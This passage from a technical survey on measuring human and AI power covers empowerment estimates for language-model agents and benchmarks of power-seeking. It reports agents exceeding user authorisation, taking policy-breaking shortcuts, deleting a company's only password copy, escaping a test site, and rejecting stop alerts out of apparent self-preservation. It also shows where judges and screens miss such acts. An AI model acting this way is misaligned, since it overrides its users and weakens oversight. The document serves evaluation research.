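$$C(s,g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ satisfies } g\\ 0 & \text{if the interaction has ended without } g\\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[C(s',g)] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $\gamma$ is a discount factor, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ depends on how the person would behave when pursuing $g$ and how the AI and everyone else would behave. The person's power is then

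$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

A person who can reliably attain any of $k$ goals without delay has $\log_2 k$ bits of power, the same as their empowerment if each goal is a separate outcome. The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1 so that reliable success counts for more than a gamble. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. For example, suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, and another can choose between two coin tosses, each of which decides between two further outcomes. With $\zeta = 2$, the first person has 1 bit of power, since $2 \times 1^2 = 2$, and the second has 0 bits, since $4 \times 0.5^2 = 1$. Both have an empowerment of 1 bit, because each person's choice determines which outcomes remain possible.

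Heitzig and Potham give three further reasons for preferring this measure to channel capacity. First, attaining goals is closer to what people ordinarily mean by power. Second, the calculation uses a realistic model of the person, who acts partly from habit, makes mistakes and may not know the code to a safe. An AI can increase this person's power by telling them the code, even though their physical options stay the same. Third, they write that the behaviour that achieves channel capacity "has no real use", because it is mostly random and serves no goal.

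The third reason is that the 2025 version gives an AI that wants to raise the person's power an incentive to make promises, such as to label its buttons correctly and always respond to them in the same way. This is because the person plans as if the AI will take the worst action it has not promised to avoid.

The measure also comes with a rule for combining the power of several people:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

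This rule gives most weight to the people with the least power. Take $\xi = 1$, and suppose that a user and a bystander can each reliably attain 8 goals, so each has 3 bits of power and $P$ is 2. An assistant then raises the user's total to 1,024 goals (10 bits) and cuts the bystander's to 4 (2 bits). The sum of their power doubles from 6 bits to 12, but $P$ falls slightly, to 1.99. An assistant that maximised $P$ would therefore not make this change, while one that maximised the sum would.

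These advantages require more assumptions. Someone has to choose the candidate goals, and the AI needs an accurate model of how people behave when pursuing them. An error in either changes the measured power.

### From attaining goals to channel capacity

In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connected the two ways of measuring a person's power. The link is a quantity they call goal revelation, which is how many bits an observer would learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. If $G$ is the goal, $\xi$ is the sequence of states that follows and $A$ is the person's sequence of actions, then

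$$B(s) \;\le\; I(G;\xi \mid s) \;\le\; I(A \to \xi \mid s) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}(s)$$

From left to right, the terms are a minimum $B$ (which depends on how often people attain their goals), goal revelation, the directed information from the person's actual actions to what happens, and closed-loop empowerment over the whole sequence of states.

The inequality on the right holds because empowerment is a maximum over all the ways a person could behave, including the way they actually do. The middle one holds because a goal can affect the world only through what the person does, so events cannot carry more information about the goal than about the actions.

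The inequality on the left takes more work. Suppose there are $N$ equally likely goals, no sequence of events satisfies two of them, and people attain the goal they pursue with average probability $p$. An observer who guesses that the person wanted whichever goal came about will be right at least that often. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns this success rate into a limit on how uncertain the observer can still be. When $p$ is greater than $1/N$, the result is

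$$B = \log_2 N - h(p) - (1-p)\log_2(N-1)$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. With two goals and a 90 per cent success rate, $B$ is 0.531 bits. With certain success, it is $\log_2 N$, the most that anyone could learn about the goal. If $p$ is $1/N$ or less, $B$ is zero. With $\zeta = 1$ and no discounting, $p$ is $2^{I_h}/N$, so raising a person's power in Heitzig and Potham's sense also raises $B$.

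A high rate of attainment therefore guarantees some revelation, and revelation guarantees at least as much empowerment. Neither guarantee works in reverse.

### The toggle board and the scrambled interface

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how much capacity and attainment can differ, using an example in which a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. An assistant can make one of two things respond to the person: a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with the goals, or the controls that lead to the goals.

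With the board, the person can flip any one of the seven switches or do nothing at each of the three steps. That gives $8^3 = 512$ possible sequences, or 9 bits of empowerment, but the person can't attain any goal. With the goal controls, the person can reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or reach none. That gives only 13 possible sequences, or 3.70 bits, but the person can attain every goal. Goal revelation is zero with the board and 2 bits with the controls. An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment will choose the board, and adding switches or steps increases the difference in empowerment between the two options.

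The board still scores higher if we count final states instead of whole sequences. After three steps, the board can be in any of 64 arrangements (6 bits), while the goal controls can lead to only five results (2.32 bits). An evaluator could reverse the ranking by leaving the switches out of the description of the outcome, which would give the board a score of zero. But the evaluator would need some idea of people's goals to know that the switches don't matter, and a capacity measure was supposed to work without knowing those goals.

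The second example shows the difference between revealing a goal and attaining it. A person has two possible goals and asks an interface for one of them. The interface delivers that goal 90 per cent of the time and visibly fails otherwise. A scrambled version delivers the other goal 90 per cent of the time.

| Interface | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining the goal | Minimum $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
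| Working | 0.9 bits | 90% | 0.531 bits |
| Scrambled | 0.9 bits | 0% | 0 bits |

An observer who knows how each interface behaves can infer the person's goal equally well from both. If the person has only these two controls, their empowerment is also 0.9 bits in both cases. The zero chance of success assumes the person keeps using the swapped controls as if they worked normally. Someone who noticed the swap could press the opposite button and again succeed 90 per cent of the time. Capacity is therefore the right measure if the person understands the interface, and otherwise attainment is.

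Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a minimum for goal revelation that a company could estimate from records of how people use its system. It compares the share of sessions in which users attain their goal, $\bar P$, with the average share of all the candidate goals that a session satisfies, $q$:

$$I(G;\xi \mid s) \ge \bar P \log_2\frac{\bar P}{q} + (1-\bar P)\log_2\frac{1-\bar P}{1-q}$$

Suppose there are ten candidate goals, users attain theirs 80 per cent of the time, and the average session satisfies two of the ten. Then $q$ is 0.2 and the minimum is 1.2 bits. The company has to check that $\bar P$ is greater than $q$, because a system that always frustrated its users would also reveal something about their goals. If it never satisfied the user's goal but always satisfied two others, the minimum would be 0.32 bits. The records also have to identify each user's goal. Ruiz-Serra and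 colleagues recommend using this number only for monitoring, because training a system on it would reward distorting it.

### How often the measures agree

The toggle board and the scrambled interface are deliberately extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 50,000 random states, 50 in each of 1,000 generated environments. In every state, a person had eight actions that led with random probabilities to five outcomes, each of which was a possible goal. The person took a single step and always chose the action most likely to achieve their goal.

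The inequalities held in every state. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the minimum $B$ 0.274 bits. The table shows how well the measures agreed within each environment. Kendall's rank correlation is 1 when two measures rank all the states in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Measures compared | Average rank correlation | Same best state |
|---|---|---|
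| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.751 | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and $B$ | 0.619 | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and $B$ | 0.581 | Not reported |

With a correlation of 0.751, the two measures agree about 88 per cent of the time on which of two random states from the same environment is higher. With a correlation of 0.581, they agree about 79 per cent of the time. The measures agreed on the best state 57.8 per cent of the time. Chance alone would give 2 per cent, because there are 50 states to choose from, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate the agreement when they compare it to a coin flip. When the measures disagreed, the gap was usually small. The state with the most revelation ranked, on average, at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

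Empowerment is therefore a fairly good guide to what a person can attain in these environments. But the environments were favourable, because every outcome was a possible goal, so there were no useless switches, and no interface was scrambled. The correlation between empowerment and revelation also fell as the environments grew, from 0.863 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.700 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. Real environments have vastly more outcomes, and most of them are irrelevant to anyone's goals.

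### What carries over to an AI system's own power

The toggle-board result applies to AI systems as well as to people, because capacity is the same for the blackout button and the lamp. An evaluator can correct for this by listing outcomes that would matter to people and estimating how likely the agent would be to bring about each one if it tried. The list would have to include outcomes that no user would ask for, because the dangerous outcomes are among them.

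The scrambled interface matters less for a capable AI agent, which can test its controls, discover that two of them are swapped and compensate. Its channel capacity is then a better guide to its power than its success rate before it discovers the swap.

The power people lose is also an unreliable measure of the power an AI has gained. Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* distinguishes AI empowerment from human disempowerment and asks what would have to be true for the first to lead to the second. For example, a robot that accidentally destroys a bridge takes away many people's options without gaining any, and an AI system that secretly collects passwords gains much power before people lose any options.

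Every measure of human power in this section calculates what people can do given how the AI actually behaves, or is assumed to behave. As the passwords show, this can miss the AI's ability to behave differently. Suppose an AI system controls the lock on an office door and always leaves it open. The staff can always get in, so their measured power is the same as if the AI had no control over the lock.

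A second calculation that assumes the AI will do the worst it can would reveal the difference. Under that assumption, the staff's chance of getting in falls from 1 to 0. This drop measures the AI's unused power over the staff. Heitzig and Potham already make a worst-case assumption when they model how cautious people plan, but they calculate people's power from the AI's actual policy. The worst-case figure would better reflect Oberman's concern with people who are free only as long as someone else chooses not to interfere.

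### Lost power compared with what?

Whether people have lost power depends on the baseline their situation is compared with. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a box traps a bystander. An assistant that acts at random may sometimes move the box and free the bystander. An assistant that leaves the box alone therefore disempowers the bystander relative to the random assistant, but not relative to one that does nothing.

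Doing nothing is not always a suitable baseline either. The driver in Oberman's example relies on an assistant for directions and gradually forgets the routes. Suppose the driver could reach 8 destinations from memory at first, but after a year can reach 64 with the assistant and only 2 without it.

| Driver | With the assistant | Without the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Never used the assistant | Not applicable | 8 destinations (3 bits) |
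| Has used it for a year | 64 destinations (6 bits) | 2 destinations (1 bit) |

The assistant gives the driver 5 bits of power if the baseline is the assistant falling silent today, which is called the stepwise inaction baseline. Perversely, this baseline makes the assistant appear more helpful the more routes the driver forgets. Compared with a driver who never had the assistant, the driver has 3 bits more power while the assistant keeps working and 2 bits less if it stops.

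Anyone who claims that an AI system has eroded people's power therefore needs a baseline in which those people never had the system, and needs to specify whether they can still count on its help. A company that reports only what its users can do with its product would record a gain in the driver's case. A regulator worried about dependence would also want a figure for what users can do without the product.

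Comparing against a baseline without the system also resolves the case of the couple who spent their savings on a wedding. If they would have spent the money anyway, the system is not responsible for the fall in their power. If it persuaded them to have a more expensive wedding, the extra cost is part of its effect.

When many AI systems erode people's power together, removing one from the baseline may change almost nothing, because another would take its place. Each system would then appear harmless even if their combined effect was large. Measuring the combined effect requires a baseline without any of them. Nobody can observe such a world, so any estimate has to rely on a model or on people who have not adopted the technology, and those people may differ from its users in other ways.

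## Measuring power in language-model agents

The measures described so far need a world already divided into states and actions. A language-model agent, which is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line, reads and writes text, which doesn't come divided this way. MATS's *Scaling Empowerment Estimation of a Language Model Agent*, a project plan from a training programme for AI safety researchers, points out that such agents come with no Markov decision process (MDP) and that inferring one would take an exponentially large number of observations.

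Many different texts can describe the same situation. If every distinct text counts as a state, an agent almost never visits the same state twice, so nobody can estimate what follows a state by counting past outcomes. There are also too many possible actions to list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible 20-token commands.

Divergence measures also have the problem that "doing nothing" has no fixed meaning for an agent that acts through text. It could mean sending an empty reply, refusing, asking a question, waiting or ending the session. If a server is running out of disk space, asking a question might bring a person in to help, while waiting would let the server crash. Silence can also be a strategy, as it was for the teacher that Cohen and colleagues trained.

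### Estimating empowerment from text

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, introduced a method called EELMA that works from records of an agent's behaviour. From each step it takes three pieces of text: what the agent observed, the action it wrote, and something it observed later. The method picks the later observation at random, with the near future more likely. If the discount factor is 0.9, it lies nine steps ahead on average. The quantity to estimate is

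$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[I(A; S_* \mid s)\big]$$

where $A$ is the agent's next action, $S_*$ is the later state, and the average covers the states that the agent visits under its policy $\pi$.

A pretrained language model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small network compresses the list to 32 numbers. Differently worded descriptions of the same grid position should get similar numbers. Other networks learn to pick the actual later observation from a batch of candidates, most of which come from other records. They do this once using only the present observation and once using the action as well. The more the action helps, the more information it carries about the future.

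Suppose an agent at a log-in page reaches the administrator's panel a quarter of the time overall, but always reaches it after typing the right password. Typing the password makes the panel four times as likely, which counts as $\log_2 4$, or 2 bits. The average of this log ratio over all the outcomes that follow an action is the action's divergence from the baseline used in mutual information.

EELMA's estimate of mutual information can be too high or too low because it is the difference between two separate estimates, whereas the variational bound of Mohamed and Rezende can err only by being too low. EELMA's estimate is sometimes negative, although true mutual information cannot be.

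Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on two games small enough for them to find the correct values by counting. GPT-4o-mini moved around a grid with boxes on it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which discs are moved between three rods. Across the states of these games, EELMA's estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the counted values. The agent on the grid scored lowest when immovable boxes shut it in and highest when it could move the boxes. Illegal moves, which changed nothing, scored much lower than legal ones.

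Evidence that the method tolerates changes in wording is mixed. When another language model rewrote every observation in varied English, the average estimate on the grid rose only slightly, from 0.149 to 0.155 bits, against a counted value of 0.134. In Tower of Hanoi it fell from 0.223 to 0.025 bits, against a counted value of 0.295. The paper's main results give a typical error of only 0.127 bits for the rewritten puzzle, which is hard to reconcile with that drop.

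### Empowerment and performance on websites

Song and colleagues propose using empowerment as a proxy for general capability, so that evaluators would not need to write thousands of tasks and grade the results. They tested this on WebArena, a set of working copies of websites where agents carry out errands such as finding a printer's price range. The four models they used, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, are now old.

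On three of the four sites, the rank correlation between estimated empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94. The fourth, an online shop, showed no clear relationship, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39. Simpler statistics correlated even more weakly with reward. The best of them, a measure of how varied the visited pages were, reached 0.16.

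The reward in these correlations shrinks with every step the agent takes. The table shows the three OpenAI models' results on the copy of Reddit, a discussion site.

| Model | Tasks completed | Reward, discounted for slowness | Estimated empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5% | 0.015 | 0.42 bits |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 0.054 | 0.71 bits |
| o3 | 17% | 0.032 | 0.39 bits |

The model that completed the most tasks had the lowest estimate. Empowerment followed speed here more than success.

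Qwen did badly on the same site, but its empowerment estimate was about as high as those of GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 43 of its 106 attempts, it left the copy for the real internet, often for the real Reddit, which made its observations more varied. Song and colleagues treat this as a case where empowerment fails to predict performance. As a measure of power, the high score is arguably right, since an agent that leaves its test environment can reach more than its evaluators intended, even if it left through confusion.

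A second failure, which is harder to defend, occurred in a simulated customer-service job for a retailer. All three sizes of Qwen2.5 completed at most 7 per cent of tasks, and the smaller models had the higher estimates. The smaller models kept inventing invalid commands, and each command produced a different error message. Because the messages depended on the agent's actions, the measure counted them as influence, much as it counts the meaningless patterns in the scribe's notebook.

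In the test closest to power-seeking, Song and colleagues removed the automatic log-in from a shop's administration site, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o with a memory of one previous step logged in on 137 of 182 tasks, and GPT-4o-mini never did. The estimate averaged 0.268 bits when GPT-4o typed valid details and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, which the agent seldom got wrong.

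Song and colleagues offer this as a way to detect an agent that gains more access than intended. In this test, though, the access was intended. The agent's instructions included the address of the page with the passwords, and it had to log in to do the tasks. EELMA identified when the agent gained access, but its calculation does not distinguish permitted from forbidden access.

### Actual behaviour and true capacity

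EELMA estimates the information in the actions an agent takes, without maximizing over the actions it could have taken. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of quantity effective empowerment and calls the channel capacity potential empowerment, which matches the distinction between exercised and potential power. The paper's version of effective empowerment measures a choice among skills, while EELMA measures single actions.

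They also prove that in a world with finitely many states, high potential empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to an unknown goal, as long as the distribution of goals favours no state. Without that condition, a state can have high empowerment and give the agent no advantage. The theoretical argument for EELMA similarly assumes that rewards are spread evenly over states, which is unlikely to be true of tasks on a website.

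In the language games, an agent's estimated empowerment can differ greatly from the channel's capacity. When Song and colleagues stopped telling the agent on the grid to reason step by step before acting, its estimated empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits. The grid and the legal moves stayed the same, so the capacity of the channel from moves to positions did not change. They also calculated the capacity with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm and found that the agents realised a smaller share of it as the puzzles grew.

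Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, divide empowerment further. Objective empowerment uses the real effects of an agent's actions, and subjective empowerment uses the effects the agent believes its actions have. True empowerment would be what the agent can actually do, given its mistaken beliefs and its preferences, but Wilson and colleagues cannot yet calculate it.

In one example, a simulated animal can go left, go right or look at a cue. One side holds cheese and the other an electric shock, and the animal cannot leave a side after entering it. Looking one step ahead, it starts with 1 bit of subjective empowerment, because left and right are the same gamble and it can choose only between that gamble and the cue. The cue shows where the cheese is, so after seeing it the animal can predict three different results and has 1.58 bits. If it enters a side first,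 it has 0 bits.

The same distinctions apply to GPT-4o-mini at the log-in page. Its objective empowerment was high, because some string of characters would have opened the panel. Its subjective empowerment is unknown because a language model, unlike the simulated animal, has no explicit table of beliefs. EELMA estimates empowerment from what the agent did, and GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182 of its attempts. When an agent fails because it doesn't know how to succeed, effective empowerment is probably the available measure closest to true empowerment.

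Effective empowerment can badly underestimate the power of an agent that succeeds reliably. Wilson and colleagues note that an animal that always wants the cheese will always go to the cue first, so its actual behaviour carries no information and its actual empowerment is zero. An agent that always typed the right password at once would also score zero at that moment, like the agent that always presses the blackout button. GPT-4o typed valid passwords 244 times and invalid ones 265 times, which gave EELMA a strong contrast to detect.

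At a log-in page, every task calls for the same action, so the estimate is low even for a competent agent. Giving the agent varied tasks reduces this problem elsewhere on a site, because a competent agent then takes different actions from the same page. The estimate therefore depends on which tasks the researchers assign, even though the method never uses the tasks as labels. The estimate would also be low for an agent that deliberately held back.

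### The least access a task needs

In divergence measures, researchers have replaced the baseline of "doing nothing" with the least that an agent must do to finish its task. *SysAdmin* uses this baseline, and Azarm and colleagues treat any excess as power-seeking. They take their definition of power-seeking from the 2023 paper by Alexander Pan and colleagues that introduced MACHIAVELLI, an early benchmark that used text-based games to measure trade-offs between reward and ethical behaviour. *SysAdmin* tests agents on a working Linux computer instead.

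Each model did ten administrative tasks in a single conversation, with up to 25 turns per task and the names of all ten visible from the start. It had to give its reasoning with every command. The researchers ran this ten times under each of four conditions: a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of the tests, a warning that they would review its work for shortcuts, both, and neither. The rate of apparent power-seeking was 1 per cent with the threat alone and about 2 per cent in the other three conditions. With only 51 flagged tasks in total, these differences are too small to show an effect.

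The judge was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the full record and looked for five kinds of excess:

- resisting shutdown
- increasing its own autonomy
- acquiring resources
- modifying the environment
- concealing what it did

It flagged too much at first, so the researchers revised its instructions. They also told it to ignore unnecessary use of administrator rights where that was standard practice, which lowers the measured rate by design.

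To correct for the judge's mistakes, two human reviewers checked its decisions. If $\hat p$ is the share of tasks that the judge flagged, $q_0$ the share of harmless tasks that it correctly passed and $q_1$ the share of power-seeking tasks that it correctly flagged, the corrected rate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

The judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks (1.82 per cent), and the reviewers rejected 11 of the 51. Azarm and colleagues assumed that the judge had missed nothing in the other 2,749, so $q_1 = 1$ and $q_0 = 0.996$. The corrected rate is then the 40 confirmed tasks divided by 2,800, or 1.43 per cent. Across models, it ranged from 0 for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

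The overall rate depends heavily on the assumption about missed cases. The reviewers found no power-seeking in 51 randomly chosen unflagged tasks, or in further unflagged tasks whose number they did not report. If 5 per cent of the unflagged tasks had contained power-seeking, the overall rate would have been above 6 per cent, but a sample of 51 would still have had a 7 per cent chance of including none of those tasks.

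The positive control, in which the prompts called for power-seeking and the judge flagged every run, is only partly reassuring. Each of its 40 runs contained ten tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the model under test and the judge. The average score was 0.093, compared with 0.06 for the same model under normal instructions. If the researchers calculated both scores the same way, the judge flagged only about one task per run even when the model was told to seek power. The control shows that the judge recognises blatant cases, but it is weaker evidence that the judge recognises subtle ones.

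### What a task requires

To set a task-minimum baseline, researchers must decide what each task requires, and people can reasonably disagree about that. After finishing its assigned work, Gemini 2.5 Pro often started the next task on the list before receiving the instructions, guessing what they would be. The judge counted this as modifying the environment. Azarm and colleagues regard much of it as hallucination, so Gemini's rate, the highest in the study, partly reflects confusion. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes went back to repair tasks it had failed earlier, explaining that its pass rate was below the termination threshold. The judge counted this as self-preservation, although an employer might have wanted the repairs.

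Azarm and colleagues' most consequential choice was to score refusals to stop separately from power-seeking, as resistance to goal modification, even though their definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination. During some tasks, they sent the model a security alert that included a code from its original instructions and told it to abandon its work. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 per cent of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of the alerts. Both models' replies expressed doubt that the alerts were genuine, and a careful administrator might doubt them too. Still, counting the refusals as power-seeking would make it common rather than rare in these models.

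Harder tasks also produced more excess. The judge flagged 8.7 per cent of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1 per cent of those that took five or fewer. An average over mostly easy tasks can therefore understate how often excess occurs when an agent gets stuck.

### Newer tests with other baselines

Four studies from May and June 2026 use a more definite standard than the judge's view of what a task needs. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave agents an official procedure and a shortcut that usually broke a written policy, such as taking computing credits from another team's budget. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fixed in advance what the user had authorised and checked the record with rules instead of an AI judge. In one of its scenarios, an agent asked to tidy a folder also deletes the only copy of a company's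 passwords.

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) offered agents six simulated tools for each task, three with low privileges and three with high ones. They checked that any one of the six could complete the task. In *FORTIS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose from a list of 20 skills, which are written descriptions of what an agent may do and how. The models did not carry anything out.

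| Study | Baseline | Range of rates |
|---|---|---|
| Azarm and colleagues | Least access the task needs, as an AI judge sees it | 0 to 5.6% of tasks |
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | The official procedure | 0 to 17.3% of attempts |
| Qu and colleagues | What the user authorised | 0.2 to 27.7% of attempts |
| Yang and colleagues | Low-privilege tools that suffice by design | Under 10% to 64.9% of tasks |
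| Li and colleagues | The least privileged adequate skill | 35.5 to 52.7% of choices |

The choice of baseline can change the assessment of a single model. GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in 168 attempts under the first of the new tests, but failed 51 per cent of the skill choices, mostly by picking a broader skill than the request needed. Nobody had told the model to prefer narrow skills, and the descriptions did not show the skills' privilege levels. The two results are compatible because a model can respect explicit rules and still take more access than it needs when no rule forbids it.

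In more than one study, agents took shortcuts or used high-privilege tools more often when they met obstacles. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked the official procedure, shortcuts rose from 4 to 37 of 210 attempts, while telling the agent that success was critical made no difference. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in 5 of the 544 tool scenarios. It switched to one in 13 more after trying one low-privilege tool, and in another 35 after trying two, although the failures were only temporary errors such as lost connections. A person might also conclude after two failures that the low-privilege tools were broken, so some of this escalation looks more like impatience than power-seeking.

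Of the 86 shortcuts that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues counted, 18 occurred in conditions where the instructions allowed them. Those cases show that the shortcut was useful to the agent, but not that the agent would break a rule to take it.

How evaluators describe the baseline to the agent can also change the result. In a small set of matched scenarios, Qu and colleagues removed the paragraph that listed what the user had authorised, and the rate at which one model exceeded its authority rose from 0 to 17.1 per cent. In the full benchmark, where they also varied other features, the effect for that model shrank to 2.6 percentage points. The software framework around the model made a larger difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded its authority in 1.1 per cent of attempts in a framework that stops to ask before continuing, and in 27.7 per cent in a more permissive one. Each rate therefore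 describes the combination of a model and its framework. The newest models in these tests date from spring 2026, so the figures may not hold for later ones.

### One agent under both kinds of test

EELMA and SysAdmin have no model in common, so their results cannot be compared directly. But their definitions imply what each would record in particular cases.

| What the agent does | Effective empowerment | Excess over the task's minimum |
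|---|---|---|
| Finds and types a password that its instructions told it to use | High, if it sometimes fails | None |
| Sends invalid commands that return varied error messages | High | None |
| Adds its own key to a server while configuring log-ins | Little until it uses the key | Yes |
| Holds unrestricted rights and never uses them | None from those rights | None |

The first two rows are false alarms for anyone who uses effective empowerment to look for power-seeking. The third is one of SysAdmin's examples of a warning sign, but EELMA would probably not detect it, because the key changes almost nothing that the agent observes in the next few steps.

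Song and colleagues suggest using their estimate as a first screen for influential behaviour. A judge could then examine the high-scoring actions and decide whether the task required them. That would remove many false alarms, but the judge would never see the new key because the screen would already have discarded it.

Neither test detects the unused rights in the last row, the case of the two AI agents and the payroll password. Channel capacity would detect them, but nobody has shown how to calculate it for an agent with a browser or a command line. An evaluator can at least list the agent's permissions, which are usually numerous. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one company's analysis, which found that cloud computing accounts used only 1 per cent of the permissions they held. A list of permissions is a crude measure of capacity because it doesn't show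 whether the agent knows how to use them or how much damage each could do. But it doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour during the test, so an agent cannot lower its score by holding back.

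## Whether either measure predicts power-seeking

An evaluator who knows what an agent could do still has to judge whether it will try to gain more power than its task needs. A capacity measure would help predict this if agents with very different goals tended to move towards positions with high capacity. A divergence measure is less suited to prediction because it is calculated from the agent's behaviour.

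### Why most goals favour more options

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008, and Nick Bostrom in 2012, that power helps with almost any goal, before anyone had proved it. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares gave an early formal model in which an agent allocates resources among separate regions of the world. Turner and colleagues then proved results for a wide range of MDPs.

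Suppose an agent must choose between shutdown and a room where it can settle permanently in any of three states. If the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, only these four final states matter. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to them. Shutdown is the best choice in the six where it gets the 4, and the room is best in the other 18.

When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean a majority in this kind of count. Their proof applies when the futures on one side of a fork include a copy of the futures on the other side, with the states renamed. Exchanging the rewards of matching states then turns any reward function that favours the smaller side into one that favours the larger, so at least as many reward functions in the count favour the larger side as the smaller. This holds whatever rewards the count starts from,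 so the result does not depend on rewards being independent or uniformly distributed.

The result applies to many worlds in which an agent can be destroyed or switched off. In Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of futures open. Most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score, therefore make it optimal to stay alive.

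Empowerment gives the right forecast at the fork, since measured over final states it is 1.58 bits in the room and zero after shutdown. But agents do not always favour the position with more options. Turner and colleagues describe a choice between a position with a POWER of 3/4, from which the agent can settle in any of three final states, and one with a POWER of 2/3, from which it can settle in only two. If rewards are independent and uniformly distributed, heading for the more powerful position is optimal with a probability of only one third, because the best final state is usually available from either position and going through the more powerful one is a detour. Empowerment would mislead an evaluator here too, since it ranks three final states above two.

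The proofs cover optimal agents in finite worlds that they can observe fully, and irregular randomness can break the symmetry that the swaps require. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but do not prove it. They state that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

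Trained systems are rarely optimal, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, that changing an agent's goal can change its choice. Suppose every goal that leads an agent to choose shutdown has $n$ altered versions that lead it to choose something else, and no two goals share an altered version. Then at least $n$ times as many goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown as to choose it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* adds that the proportion of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the power at stake.

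Developers, however, train a system until it behaves well rather than choosing its goals at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask how much that helps. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour fit both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

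Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, but can never return to any state it saw in training. Training has not constrained the rewards of the new states, so swapping the rewards of any two gives another goal that fits the training record equally well. If a goal makes shutdown optimal, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can revisit makes it optimal to carry on, because the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once but can collect the reward for the other state repeatedly.

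The swap works only if the discounted visits to the other state add up to more than one. A state that the agent reaches on the tenth step and never leaves counts as 3.9 visits with a discount factor of 0.9, while one that it reaches on the third step and stays in counts as only half a visit with a discount factor of 0.5. If $n$ states meet this condition, the agent avoids shutdown for at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals in the set, which is 99 per cent when $n$ is 99.

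Some of the assumptions make shutdown unattractive from the start. For instance, rewards are never negative, whereas an agent that received a negative reward at every step might prefer shutdown. The most important assumption is that training picks a goal from the set at random. A system that learned to value honesty in many familiar situations would presumably give it some value in a new one, which would make the swapped goals much less likely than the original. Krakovna and Kramar list this among the assumptions they would like later work to relax or test.

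### POWER in a shared maze

One agent can gain power without another losing it. In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and Suo (2022) studied when one agent's gain does reduce another's power, using a 31-cell maze shared by two agents that stand for a human and an AI. The human agent first learned the best policy for each of many random goals while alone in the maze. The AI agent then learned its best response to each of those policies. The human agent's policies stayed fixed during this stage because Harris and Suo assume that an AI would learn much faster than a person. An agent's POWER, for given positions of the two agents, is its normalised future reward averaged over many pairs of goals.

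The two agents' goals were unrelated, yet their POWER was negatively correlated across the 961 pairs of positions. The human agent had the most POWER when it stood at a junction and the AI agent was at a dead end. Harris and Suo then added a rule that the agents could not occupy the same cell. The rule weakened the negative correlation when the agents were short-sighted, because both had less POWER when next to each other. When the agents were far-sighted, the rule strengthened the negative correlation, and the AI agent had the most POWER where it could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor.

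The advantage of trapping the human agent appeared fairly abruptly as the discount factor rose, so an evaluator who measured POWER over too short a horizon would have missed it.

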